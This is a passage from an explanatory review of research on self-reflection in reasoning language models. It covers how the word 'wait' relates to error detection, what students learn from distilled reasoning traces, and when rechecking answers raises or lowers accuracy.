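A more frequent "wait" could mean that a model notices more errors, or that it doubts everything more often. To separate these possibilities, Kou and colleagues used an injected-error test:

1. They took the opening steps of a solution, all of them correct.
2. They made a copy and put one arithmetic error into it.
3. They had the model continue from each version.
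4. They recorded whether a reflection marker appeared within the next two sentences.

For the fence problem, the correct version might say "20 ÷ 5 = 4 gaps" and the altered one "20 ÷ 5 = 5 gaps". A marker after the altered version is a hit, and a marker after the correct version is a false alarm. Two standard formulas from signal detection theory combine the rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

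c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the marker better separates errors from correct steps. A lower c means the model writes the marker more readily, whether or not there is an error. The results below are for "wait" alone, in Olmo 3 7B before and after RL-Zero training.

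| | After an error | After correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The model got better at noticing errors and also became more prone to doubt correct work. The first change was much larger, contrary to the team's prediction that "wait" would lose its connection to errors. The team saw the same pattern when it counted every reflection marker.

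The second change still matters, because most steps in a good trace are correct. Suppose that one step in twenty contains an error. With the rates before training, about 11% of the markers would follow an error, and with the rates after training about 13%. Nearly nine in ten would still follow correct work. (The one-in-twenty figure is only for illustration, and real errors may be harder to notice than injected arithmetic slips.)

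Olmo models that were fine-tuned first didn't show the same shift. For all markers together, c fell only from −0.14 to −0.19 in the 7-billion-parameter model. It rose from −0.20 to −0.05 in the 32-billion-parameter model, which became slightly less prone to express doubt.

After a false alarm, the model may check the correct step and keep it rather than abandon it. Kou and colleagues tried to measure what happens next by inserting "Wait," after correct steps. According to the language model they used as a judge, the final RL-Zero model revised the step in 20.8% of continuations after "Wait," compared with 5.5% after "Next,". Only 0.3% of the revisions after "Wait," replaced a correct value with a wrong one. But the judge agreed poorly with human annotators and missed most of the revisions they found, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an extra "wait" makes a model abandon a correct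 answer.

### What a word count can miss

A model can reflect without using the words on a researcher's list. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiment, Qwen at first wrote out its checks ("8*35 is 280 which is too high"). Later in training, it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on them. Counting such words would make this look like a decline in checking. The 17 zero-RL runs therefore show that reinforcement learning rarely produces the word "wait", but not how much silent checking it produces.

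Language models can misjudge which sentences contain reflection. Kou and colleagues had human experts label 60 sentences that Olmo 3 wrote before RL-Zero training and late in it. By the experts' labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one automated judge's, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%. A second automated judge's results were close to the experts'. Several of the earlier studies, including Gandhi and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues', relied partly on automated judges of this kind.

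Most of the evidence on where the word comes from is also observational. The models that Kou and colleagues compared differ in their data and training recipes, not only in whether they had seen reasoning traces, and each released series of checkpoints comes from a single training run. The zero-RL models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, were trained with outcome rewards, and were tested mainly on English mathematics problems.

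The zero-RL comparison doesn't include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, with which the argument began. Liu and colleagues list it at 685 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the largest model in the comparison. Their samples show that it could write "wait" before reinforcement learning, so the word probably didn't originate with R1-Zero. But they left "wait" out of their count, so their results can't show how much of the sudden increase came from a habit the base model already had.

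## What do models learn by imitating another model's reasoning?

Distillation trains a student model on reasoning traces written by a teacher model. The student picks up the teacher's habit of rechecking along with much of its skill. It can learn where the teacher tends to write "wait" without learning to spot the errors that prompted it, which in principle could make it abandon correct answers. The main experiments on imitation don't settle whether this happens, because they measured accuracy, length or wording and didn't count abandoned answers.

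### How copying could go wrong

If the teacher model wrote "wait" because it had detected a mistake, the student model has to detect the same mistake to predict the word well during fine-tuning. A student that can't detect it can still lower its loss by learning how often "wait" appears in similar passages.

Suppose one in ten of the teacher's steps is wrong. The teacher writes "wait" after 60% of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones, and after "wait" it always revises a wrong step and never a correct one. In 100 steps, it writes "wait" 15 times and revises 6 wrong steps. A student that can't tell correct steps from wrong ones at all gets the lowest loss by giving "wait" a probability of 15% after every step, and a revision a probability of 40% after every "wait". If one in ten of the student's own steps is also wrong, then in 100 steps it revises, on average, about five correct steps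 and less than one wrong step.

These numbers are invented, and real students do better, partly because a check can supply new information. In line 3 of the fence trace, for example, the model lists the positions of the posts, so a student that copies this kind of check can count the posts again. The danger is greater when the student copies expressions of doubt but not the steps that should resolve it.

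A teacher's rate of checking may also suit its own errors better than the student's. Frequent checks make sense for a teacher working on problems it often gets wrong at first. A student that checks as often on problems it nearly always gets right has few errors to fix, and each check could introduce one. On harder problems, the student may make mistakes that the teacher never made, so the traces contain no examples of catching them. In a related result about the style of solutions rather than checking, *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that a small model can perform worse after training on a stronger model's polished answers than after training on its own.

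Developers often keep only the traces that end in a correct answer. These traces can't contain any abandonment, which by definition ends in a wrong answer. A student trained on them could still abandon correct answers, but only by badly carrying out a check it had copied from them.

### Fifty unanswerable questions

A small experiment shows that a student model can quickly pick up its teacher's habits. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, on 50 DeepSeek-R1 responses to questions that lack a fact needed to answer them. The questions were formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"

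They then tested the student on grade-school word problems, some intact and some with a necessary number removed. Its average response to the intact problems grew from 272 tokens to 1,838, although it had trained only on unanswerable questions. On the problems with a missing number, the average grew from 262 tokens to 2,447. Its abstention rate on these problems, the share it said had no answer, fell from 34.0% to 5.2%. Accuracy on the intact problems fell from 91.9% to 90.7%.

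When Fan and colleagues tested R1 itself on the formula questions, every trace expressed a suspicion that something was missing, usually within the first two steps, but R1 abstained only 6% of the time. The student's training examples therefore mostly showed a model raising the problem and answering anyway, which probably explains why the student abstained less after training. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to teaching abandonment by example. But a passing suspicion is weaker than a stated answer, and Fan and colleagues don't report whether the student's traces expressed the same suspicion before it answered.

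The experiment measures response length and abstention, not abandonment. The 1.2-point drop on intact problems may be due to chance, and it doesn't show how many correct answers the student reached and then changed. The experiment also had no comparison student trained on 50 short responses, or on 50 of R1's responses to solvable problems, so it can't separate the effect of R1's style from the effect of the strange questions.

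### Separating style from substance

If a student model learns only the form of reasoning, corrupting the content of its training traces should have little effect on its accuracy. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They collected 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, and altered them in several ways. They also assembled a similar-sized set of traces that ended in wrong answers. The table gives each student's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

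| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All reflection keywords removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

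(The team's own table gives the original model's average as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters far more than the content of its steps. The large differences in accuracy support this conclusion, but a student can do without only so much of the content. When the team replaced every digit, accuracy fell to 2.7%. The small differences are weak evidence because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Three problems account for most of the gap between students trained on correct traces and those trained on traces with wrong answers, and removing half of the keywords appeared to do less damage than removing a fifth.

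The shuffled traces give the clearest evidence that a student can learn to use words like "wait" without learning what they are for. More than 92% of that student's responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Li and colleagues had used another model to split the traces where the reasoning turned back or checked itself, so many of the pieces probably opened with these words. Shuffling moved such pieces to the front, and the student copied that placement. Deleting two-thirds of the steps instead produced a student that used the keywords 45 times as often as the original model but was no more accurate (53.5%). However, both students learned from damaged traces, and a student that sees "wait" in its proper place has a better chance of learning its purpose.

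In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) identified patterns of structure and wording in successful reasoning traces, then built synthetic traces to reproduce them. Student models trained on the synthetic traces performed about as well as those trained on real ones. Performance rose even when the researchers altered the synthetic traces to lead to wrong answers. Lippmann and Yang infer that distilled reasoning relies heavily on surface patterns.

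*Shape of Thought* (2025) offers another explanation for why wrong answers do so little harm. It reports that model-written traces with wrong final answers can improve a student more than correct solutions written by people. Many of these traces, it notes, contain correct intermediate steps, and their wording is closer to what the student would write. The fence trace ends in a wrong answer, but its first three lines are correct. A student trained on it would learn how to count the posts, and perhaps also to discard the result. Some of Li and colleagues' wrong-answer traces may also have abandoned correct answers, but the students' accuracy doesn't show whether they learned to do the same.

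Students may also copy the length of a teacher's reasoning without learning when a problem needs it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how many tokens models used on problems with how long people took on them. Across 14 models, the study found a correlation of 0.64 for teachers trained with reinforcement learning, but this relationship broke down in the distilled students. Distilled students can still use more tokens on harder problems, though. Li and colleagues' student, trained on the unaltered traces, averaged 3,972 tokens on MATH-500 and 15,902 on the much harder AIME 2024.

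### The case for copied reflection

Some researchers think distillation works largely because of the copied habits. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 write one response to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on all the responses, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. They compared the result with three zero-RL models that other teams had trained from the same base on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

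| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Average tokens, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled on 920 traces | 61.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 13,975 |
| DAPO-32B (zero-RL) | 50.6% | 32.9% | 48.7% | 7,916 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (zero-RL) | 41.9% | 33.3% | 57.7% | 10,174 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo 32B (zero-RL) | 27.3% | 10.2% | 48.4% | 1,182 |
| Base model | 16.8% | 8.3% | 34.9% | 1,148 |

The distilled model wrote much like R1. It often used "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which hardly appeared in DAPO-32B's responses. Hu, Lu and colleagues argue that the distilled model had learned to try several approaches and monitor its own progress, and that this flexibility helps when it isn't clear at first how to solve a problem. When they blocked it from writing such words, its accuracy fell but remained comparable, and it tried to express the same behaviour in other ways, which suggests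 that it had learned more than the words themselves.

The distilled model's gain may not have come from rechecking. R1's traces also contain mathematics from a model about twenty times larger than the student, and the distilled model wrote longer responses to the AIME problems than any of the zero-RL models. Response length also complicates Li and colleagues' deletion experiment. As they acknowledge, deleting the examples of dead ends and backtracking shortened the student's responses. They take it as evidence of those examples' importance that the student did worse than the original model when trained only on written-up solutions.

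A theoretical result supports the idea that models can learn to backtrack from examples. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses a simplified reasoning task in which some fine-tuned models need an exponentially growing amount of computation to find an answer. It proves that a student fine-tuned on the traces of a model trained with reinforcement learning can avoid this because the traces show efficient backtracking. The proof assumes that the student minimises its loss over the teacher's whole distribution of traces, which is very different from fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 examples.

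Copied reflection could also help overall while still leading models to abandon some correct answers. The gain of about 12 points from Li and colleagues' unaltered traces is a net figure, so some correct answers could have been lost.

### Doubt and correct answers

If student models copied doubt without judgement, their traces would often express doubt, but this would be a poor predictor of whether the answer was right. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found roughly this pattern in reasoning models generally. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of text and image problems. They used GPT-4o to label each trace for nine behaviours, including expressing uncertainty and revising an earlier step.

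Reasoning models expressed uncertainty three to seven times as often as comparable models without reasoning training. To see how each behaviour related to success, Nyandwi and colleagues calculated its "lift":

lift = P(correct | behaviour present) − P(correct | behaviour absent)

Expressing uncertainty had a lift of −13.9 percentage points in language models and −16.1 in models that also read images. The paper stresses that this isn't a causal estimate. Problem difficulty could explain much of the lift, since models have more reason to express doubt about problems they are likely to get wrong.

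They therefore sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared traces of the same problem. The last two columns show the results for the reasoning and ordinary versions of Qwen3-4B, the model that produced the traces.

| Behaviour | Lift, all language models | Same problem, reasoning | Same problem, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Testing hypotheses | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
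| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |

In the reasoning model, expressions of doubt no longer predicted lower accuracy, or whether an answer was correct at all. On the same problem, traces in which the model revised something were much more likely to be correct than traces in which it didn't. This is evidence against the idea that revisions mostly do harm, though a minority still could.

One of the behaviours most strongly associated with correct answers was "confidence calibration", meaning that the model's expressed certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. Its lift was 79.6 points in language models, but this figure may be inflated because GPT-4o was given the correct answer while labelling. That made it unlikely to label a confident argument for a wrong answer as well calibrated.

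Nyandwi and colleagues also compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B after fine-tuning but before preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The version fine-tuned for reasoning expressed uncertainty in 33.1% of its traces and corrected itself in 34.5%. Both figures were 1.0% for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The two versions started from the same base model, so the difference must have arisen during fine-tuning, and imitation is the obvious cause. But their training data differed in other ways too, and the comparison doesn't show which examples were responsible.

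Reflection seems to help most after something has gone wrong. When a trace on a MATH-500 problem contained at least one detected fault, reasoning models still reached the correct answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, ordinary models did better both on faulty traces (24.5% to 11.1%) and overall (58.4% to 54.1%). Nyandwi and colleagues attribute this to questions that reward recognising the form of an argument quickly.

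### Testing for right-to-wrong changes

To show that imitation causes abandonment, researchers would need to change what a student imitates and then count the correct answers it loses. One version of the experiment would go as follows:

1. Start with a base model that rarely rechecks, and fine-tune two copies of it on traces of the same problems. One copy gets the traces as the teacher wrote them. The other gets traces in which worked mathematics of equal length replaces any rechecking after a correct answer.
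2. Give both students the same partial solutions, each ending just after a correct answer.
3. Sample many continuations from each student and count how many end in a wrong answer.
4. Repeat this with partial solutions that end in a wrong answer, and count the repairs.

Giving both students the same partial solutions matters because otherwise a student that solved more problems at the first attempt would also have more correct answers to lose. Matching the length of the training traces separates the effect of rechecking from the effect of long traces. Cutting the traces short would not separate them. If the student trained on the original traces lost more correct answers, imitation of rechecking would be the cause. The number of wrong answers each student corrected would show whether rechecking was still useful overall. A third copy, trained on its own successful traces instead of the teacher's,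 could test whether the problem comes from imitating another model's checks.

The experiment would have to be large, because small open models rarely abandon correct answers. Researchers would need about 3,800 independent continuations from each student to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the abandonment rate from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more in practice, because abandonment clusters in particular problems.

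## Can models check their own answers well enough for rechecking to pay?

Rechecking every answer helps a model that is often wrong but harms one that is nearly always right, even if the checks are equally good, because the more accurate model has few wrong answers to fix and many correct ones it could abandon. In the available measurements of reasoning models, rechecking starts to do more harm than good when about 90% of first answers are correct.

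### The break-even point

Let p be the share of problems on which the first answer is correct. The repair rate, g, is the probability that rechecking turns a wrong answer into a correct one. The overturn rate, f, is the probability that it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. After one recheck of every answer, the correct answers are the right ones that survived, p(1 − f), plus the wrong ones that the model repaired, (1 − p)g. Subtracting p gives the effect of the recheck:

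change in accuracy = (1 − p)g − pf

The change is positive only when p is below g/(f + g).

Suppose g is 0.20 and f is 0.02, so a recheck is ten times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to overturn a correct one. The threshold is 0.20 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.91. The table shows the results for 1,000 problems.

| First answers correct | Repaired | Overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 10 | +9.0 points |
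| 909 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 980 | 4 | 20 | −1.6 points |

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defined these two rates, before reasoning models became common, as a model's ability to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the break-even condition as g > f × p/(1 − p), where g is the repair rate, f is the overturn rate, and p is the share of first answers that are correct. The multiplier p/(1 − p) rises from 3 when p is 75% to 19 when p is 95%. At 95%, no repair rate can make up for an overturn rate above 1/19 (5.3%), because repairing every wrong answer would gain only 5 points.

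If a model keeps rechecking at the same rates, its accuracy moves towards the threshold from either side. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the accuracy after t rounds:

accuracy after t rounds = L + (1 − f − g)ᵗ × (p − L), where L = g/(f + g)

With the rates above, accuracy that starts at 98% falls to 93% after five rounds of rechecking, and accuracy that starts at 50% rises to 79%. Such predictions closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds across a range of models and tasks. But in those tests, each round gave the model only its latest answer. A reasoning trace contains all the model's earlier checks, so a third check is unlikely to be independent of the first two. Yang and colleagues leave long reasoning traces to future work.

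The formula is exact for any set of problems on which someone has measured p, f and g, but applying those rates to another set is risky because they vary with the problem. Of the three models in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate got 94% of its answers right but repaired only 16.7% of its errors, while the two weaker models repaired 26.8% and 29.1%. The strongest model's errors may have been the hardest to fix. At that accuracy and repair rate, its overturn rate would have to stay below about 1.1% for rechecking to raise its accuracy.

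Averages also hide differences between problems in a set. The cases where models abandon correct answers are concentrated in particular problems, so a model that rechecked only its doubtful answers could improve even at 98% accuracy.

### Gains and losses from a second attempt

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) gave 29 open models their own answers and asked them to reconsider. Accuracy fell in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (questions about whether correlations imply a cause). The next table gives the rates and thresholds for three reasoning models, calculated from Zhang's counts.

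| Model and test | First answers correct (p) | Repair rate (g) | Overturn rate (f) | Threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | 92.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 88.6% | +7.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91.5% | −0.3 |

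On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had the lowest overturn rate in the table but still lost accuracy. It overturned 31 of its 1,220 correct answers and repaired 27 of its 99 wrong ones. The net loss of four answers could easily be chance, but the formula predicts a small loss for a model that starts just above its threshold. The overturn and repair rates in *REIN* also give a threshold of about 92%.

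An older result for a larger model fits the same pattern. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly, but only 183 after reconsidering. Reitich calculates that it changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones, since it had only 9 wrong answers to fix.

The rates also depend on the wording of the request. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers increased the number of correct answers overturned by more than the number of wrong answers repaired.

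A separate second attempt differs from rechecking within a trace, and some of its apparent corrections may not be real. Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit a 1,024-token limit before finishing its first trace on 650 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, so a second attempt may have helped simply by giving it more tokens. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) also warns that in small and medium-sized models, an apparent self-correction can be a fix to the answer's format.

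### Rechecks inside a reasoning trace

Kang and colleagues' comparison of first and final answers suggests that rechecking within a trace usually helps, if only slightly. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied checks on intermediate results, such as a sum halfway through a solution. They used GPT-5 to label the steps in traces from four models on mathematics problems. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up about 40–58% of the reflective steps. Around 85–95% of these rechecks only confirmed what the model already had, and the remaining 5–15% or so found an error. The share may depend heavily on the sample, since the team later labelled about 30% of 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems as necessary.

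The labels had no category for a recheck that replaces a right result with a wrong one, so they don't show how often this happened. To test what happens without rechecks, the researchers used a small classifier to detect each time one was starting, then inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. This lowered average accuracy over five benchmarks by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and shortened traces by 11–13%.

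Long and colleagues then suppressed a recheck only if similar past rechecks had rarely found errors. Accuracy changed by +0.5, +0.6 and −0.9 points for the three models, and traces became 8–9% shorter. Rechecks therefore seem to add a point or two of accuracy on average, and a minority of them seem to produce most of that gain. Differences this small are uncertain, especially because two of the five benchmarks are the short AIME exams.

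### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

A model checking its own answer can accept a wrong one (false acceptance) or reject a right one (false rejection). False acceptance wastes the check but leaves the answer unchanged, while false rejection may lead the model to abandon a correct answer. A single figure for checking accuracy doesn't separate the two errors.

Even a false rejection does no lasting harm unless the model then replaces the right answer with a wrong one. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses this split for a system that corrects claims about chemistry, and *The Calibration Floor* uses it for self-correction:

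f = (chance of rejecting a right answer) × (chance of then ending with a wrong one)

g = (chance of rejecting a wrong answer) × (chance of then ending with a right one)

A model that rejects 10% of its right answers and changes 20% of those to wrong ones has an overturn rate of 2%. If it rejects 40% of its wrong answers and fixes half of those, its repair rate is 20%. Line 4 of the fence trace shows both parts of an overturn, as the model doubts the post at 0 and then recounts without it.

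Models sometimes change an answer without first rejecting it, which the split doesn't account for. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%, presumably because a second attempt can succeed even when the model hasn't found the error. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%.

Knowing that an answer is wrong may not be enough for a model to fix it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions that met certain rules, explain why the failed ones had failed, and try again. When a second attempt also failed, it broke the same kind of rule 85% of the time. The models retried only failed questions, so the experiment didn't test whether they would overturn correct answers.

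Models seem more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one, at least on medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about such images and then judge the answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. False acceptance was more frequent than false rejection in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

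Jin and colleagues found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each model's errors were. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, since 79.0% of the new attempts repeated the original error or a compatible one. In another test, the models used their own verdicts as feedback for five rounds and corrected only 1.5–5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

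These figures probably overstate the problem for mathematics. The team found that false acceptance was 22–34 points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones. A model can check a sum by another method, but a model that misreads a scan is likely to misread it again. Still, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that training for reasoning can strengthen this bias.

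False rejection has a different cause. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models became worse at recognising correct answers as problems became harder, while their ability to catch wrong answers showed no consistent link with difficulty. In many false rejections, the checker had solved the problem incorrectly itself, then rejected the correct answer because it didn't match. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly attributes false acceptance to too little checking and false rejection to incorrect checking. Making a model check for longer could therefore reduce false acceptance without reducing false rejection.

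Some rejections counted as false are right, because the answer key is wrong. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), when GPT-5 mini and stronger models rejected proofs labeled correct, most of those proofs contained serious errors that the dataset's annotators had missed. Smaller models, however, rejected many proofs without good reason.

*The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often large commercial models abandon a right answer. It searched the reasoning logs of four models for the correct answers to Japanese riddles. The share of a model's wrong responses with the correct answer in the log ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview to 39% for Grok 4. Some of these answers were probably passing guesses, which would not count as abandonment.

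### Why a weak checker can be enough

All this might suggest that models need to become much better checkers before rechecking can help. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove that under certain conditions they don't. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) Their theorem concerns a model that solves a problem in n steps:

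1. The model proposes a step, which is right with probability q.
2. It checks the step, rejecting a right one with probability r and accepting a wrong one with probability a.
3. If it rejects the step, it throws it away and draws a new one from the same starting point.
4. If it accepts the step, it moves on. A single accepted mistake makes the final answer wrong.

Without checking, the chance of getting every step right is qⁿ. With checking, a right step gets through on any given try with probability q(1 − r), and a wrong one with probability (1 − q)a. The model keeps trying until something gets through, so:

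P(accepted step is right) = q(1 − r) ÷ [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a]

This is greater than q whenever r + a is less than 1, so checking helps if the model accepts right steps more often than it accepts wrong ones. A checker that guesses at random has r + a = 1 and leaves accuracy unchanged.

For example, a model that gets each step right with probability q = 0.8 solves a ten-step problem 11% of the time without checking. A poor checker that rejects half of the right steps and accepts 40% of the wrong ones raises this to 16%. A better one that rejects 30% of the right steps and accepts 20% of the wrong ones raises it to 50%.

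The theorem assumes an unlimited budget, but false rejections can greatly increase the number of attempts needed. The expected number is n ÷ [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a]. If the checker rejects 90% of right steps and accepts 5% of wrong ones, r + a is still below 1, but the ten-step problem now takes about 111 attempts on average, and a model with a token limit might run out of tokens before finishing.

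The theorem also assumes that the probabilities stay constant, so that a rejected step is no evidence that the next one will fail. In practice, a rejection may be a sign that the model is more likely to err at that point. Yu and colleagues show that the limit on false rejections is then stricter.

The theorem is consistent with the break-even formula, even though r + a < 1 doesn't depend on how accurate the model already is. The difference lies in what replaces a rejected answer. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time, rejects 10% of its right answers and accepts 60% of its wrong ones. If it replaces each rejected answer with one fresh attempt, also right 98% of the time, only 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% of its right answers become wrong, and accuracy rises by 0.6 points. But if it replaces 20% of the right answers it rejects with wrong ones, and corrects only half of the wrong answers it rejects,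 the rates are those of the first example (g = 0.20, f = 0.02) and accuracy falls by 1.6 points.

When a model rechecks an answer within a trace, it continues from its own expression of doubt instead of starting afresh, and may look for a reason to justify that doubt, as in line 4 of the fence trace. A weak checker may therefore be good enough only if the model can still solve the problem after expressing doubt.

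Yu and colleagues tested their ideas on tiny models with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. Checking generally improved accuracy when false rejections were rare. In multiplication, reinforcement learning then reduced false rejections but increased false acceptances, so the models became more lenient but no better at telling correct work from incorrect work. In the injected-error test, by contrast, Olmo 3 became more likely to doubt correct steps and also better at noticing errors. The tiny models solve two narrow tasks without using language, so Olmo 3 is the better guide to ordinary reasoning models.

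### Do models already know when they are right?

A rival view is that models have information about whether an answer is correct but fail to use it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each intermediate answer was correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored above 0.9 for the best pairing of model and mathematics benchmark. Stopping the model once the probe rated an answer likely enough to be correct reduced token use by up to 24% with no loss of accuracy. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) likewise reports an internal confidence signal that predicts which errors a model can correct.

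A probe learns from answers that researchers have already marked, so its success doesn't show that the model itself could use the information. The probe may also partly detect which problems are easy. Transfer is limited, too, as a probe trained on grade-school mathematics scored only 0.56 on logic problems. Early stopping saved tokens, but the team doesn't report that it kept the model from abandoning correct answers.

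### Training models to check

If poor checking causes overthinking, training a model only to check solutions should reduce overthinking. *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning reasoning models to judge whether a given solution was correct. The training examples contained no shortened reasoning traces to imitate, and the models learned only to output one of two fixed verdicts.

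DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average response on MATH-500 fell from 3,790 tokens to 2,125, while its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8%. On AIME 2025, its average response fell from 14,321 tokens to 10,287, and its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 40.8%.

The controls suggest that learning to tell right from wrong solutions caused the change. Traces also became shorter when the team swapped the two verdicts or replaced them with "North" and "South", but not when it assigned the verdicts at random. So training on short replies alone doesn't explain the effect.

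Chen, Ma and colleagues also measured how likely the model was to write "Wait" next, using correct traces for 50 problems, each cut just before its first "Wait". Training on verdicts substantially lowered this probability. But when the researchers inserted an arithmetic error, the probability was about one point higher than in the original model. A model fine-tuned in the usual way to write shorter solutions became less likely to write "Wait" with or without the error.

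This is the most direct evidence that better checking can reduce needless doubt without suppressing useful doubt. However, the traces were cut where the original model had written "Wait", so almost any retrained model might have appeared less likely to write it there. The contrast between correct and altered traces is therefore more informative than the drop itself. The experiment also didn't measure what happened after "Wait", so it doesn't give an overturn rate.

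Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, used reinforcement learning instead. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions, for the same number of steps. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
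|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models that were trained only to judge solutions could solve problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and used far fewer tokens. The team also claims that learning to solve problems doesn't improve checking. When the models checked solutions written by another model, this held for the two smaller ones, whose accuracy changed by +0.4 and −4.6 points after training to solve. But the largest model's accuracy rose by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to judge.

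Chen, Wang and colleagues then gave the 7-billion-parameter models partial solutions with mistakes inserted. The one trained to judge recovered much more often than the one trained to solve, which suggests a higher repair rate. The team didn't test partial solutions that had already reached the correct answer, so the effect on the overturn rate is unknown. These were also ordinary instruction-following models before training, with traces much shorter than those of most reasoning models.

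Developers have begun to use the method on a larger scale. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding rounds of self-checking to reinforcement learning when the model's progress stalls and reports faster training and better solutions. It notes that even advanced reasoning models often struggle to judge their own work.

Training models to check their answers has shortened traces at similar accuracy, but none of these results shows that it reduces abandonment. Final accuracy depends on p, f and g, and training could change all three. A model might solve more problems at the first attempt but abandon just as many correct answers, or it might abandon fewer correct answers but also repair fewer wrong ones.

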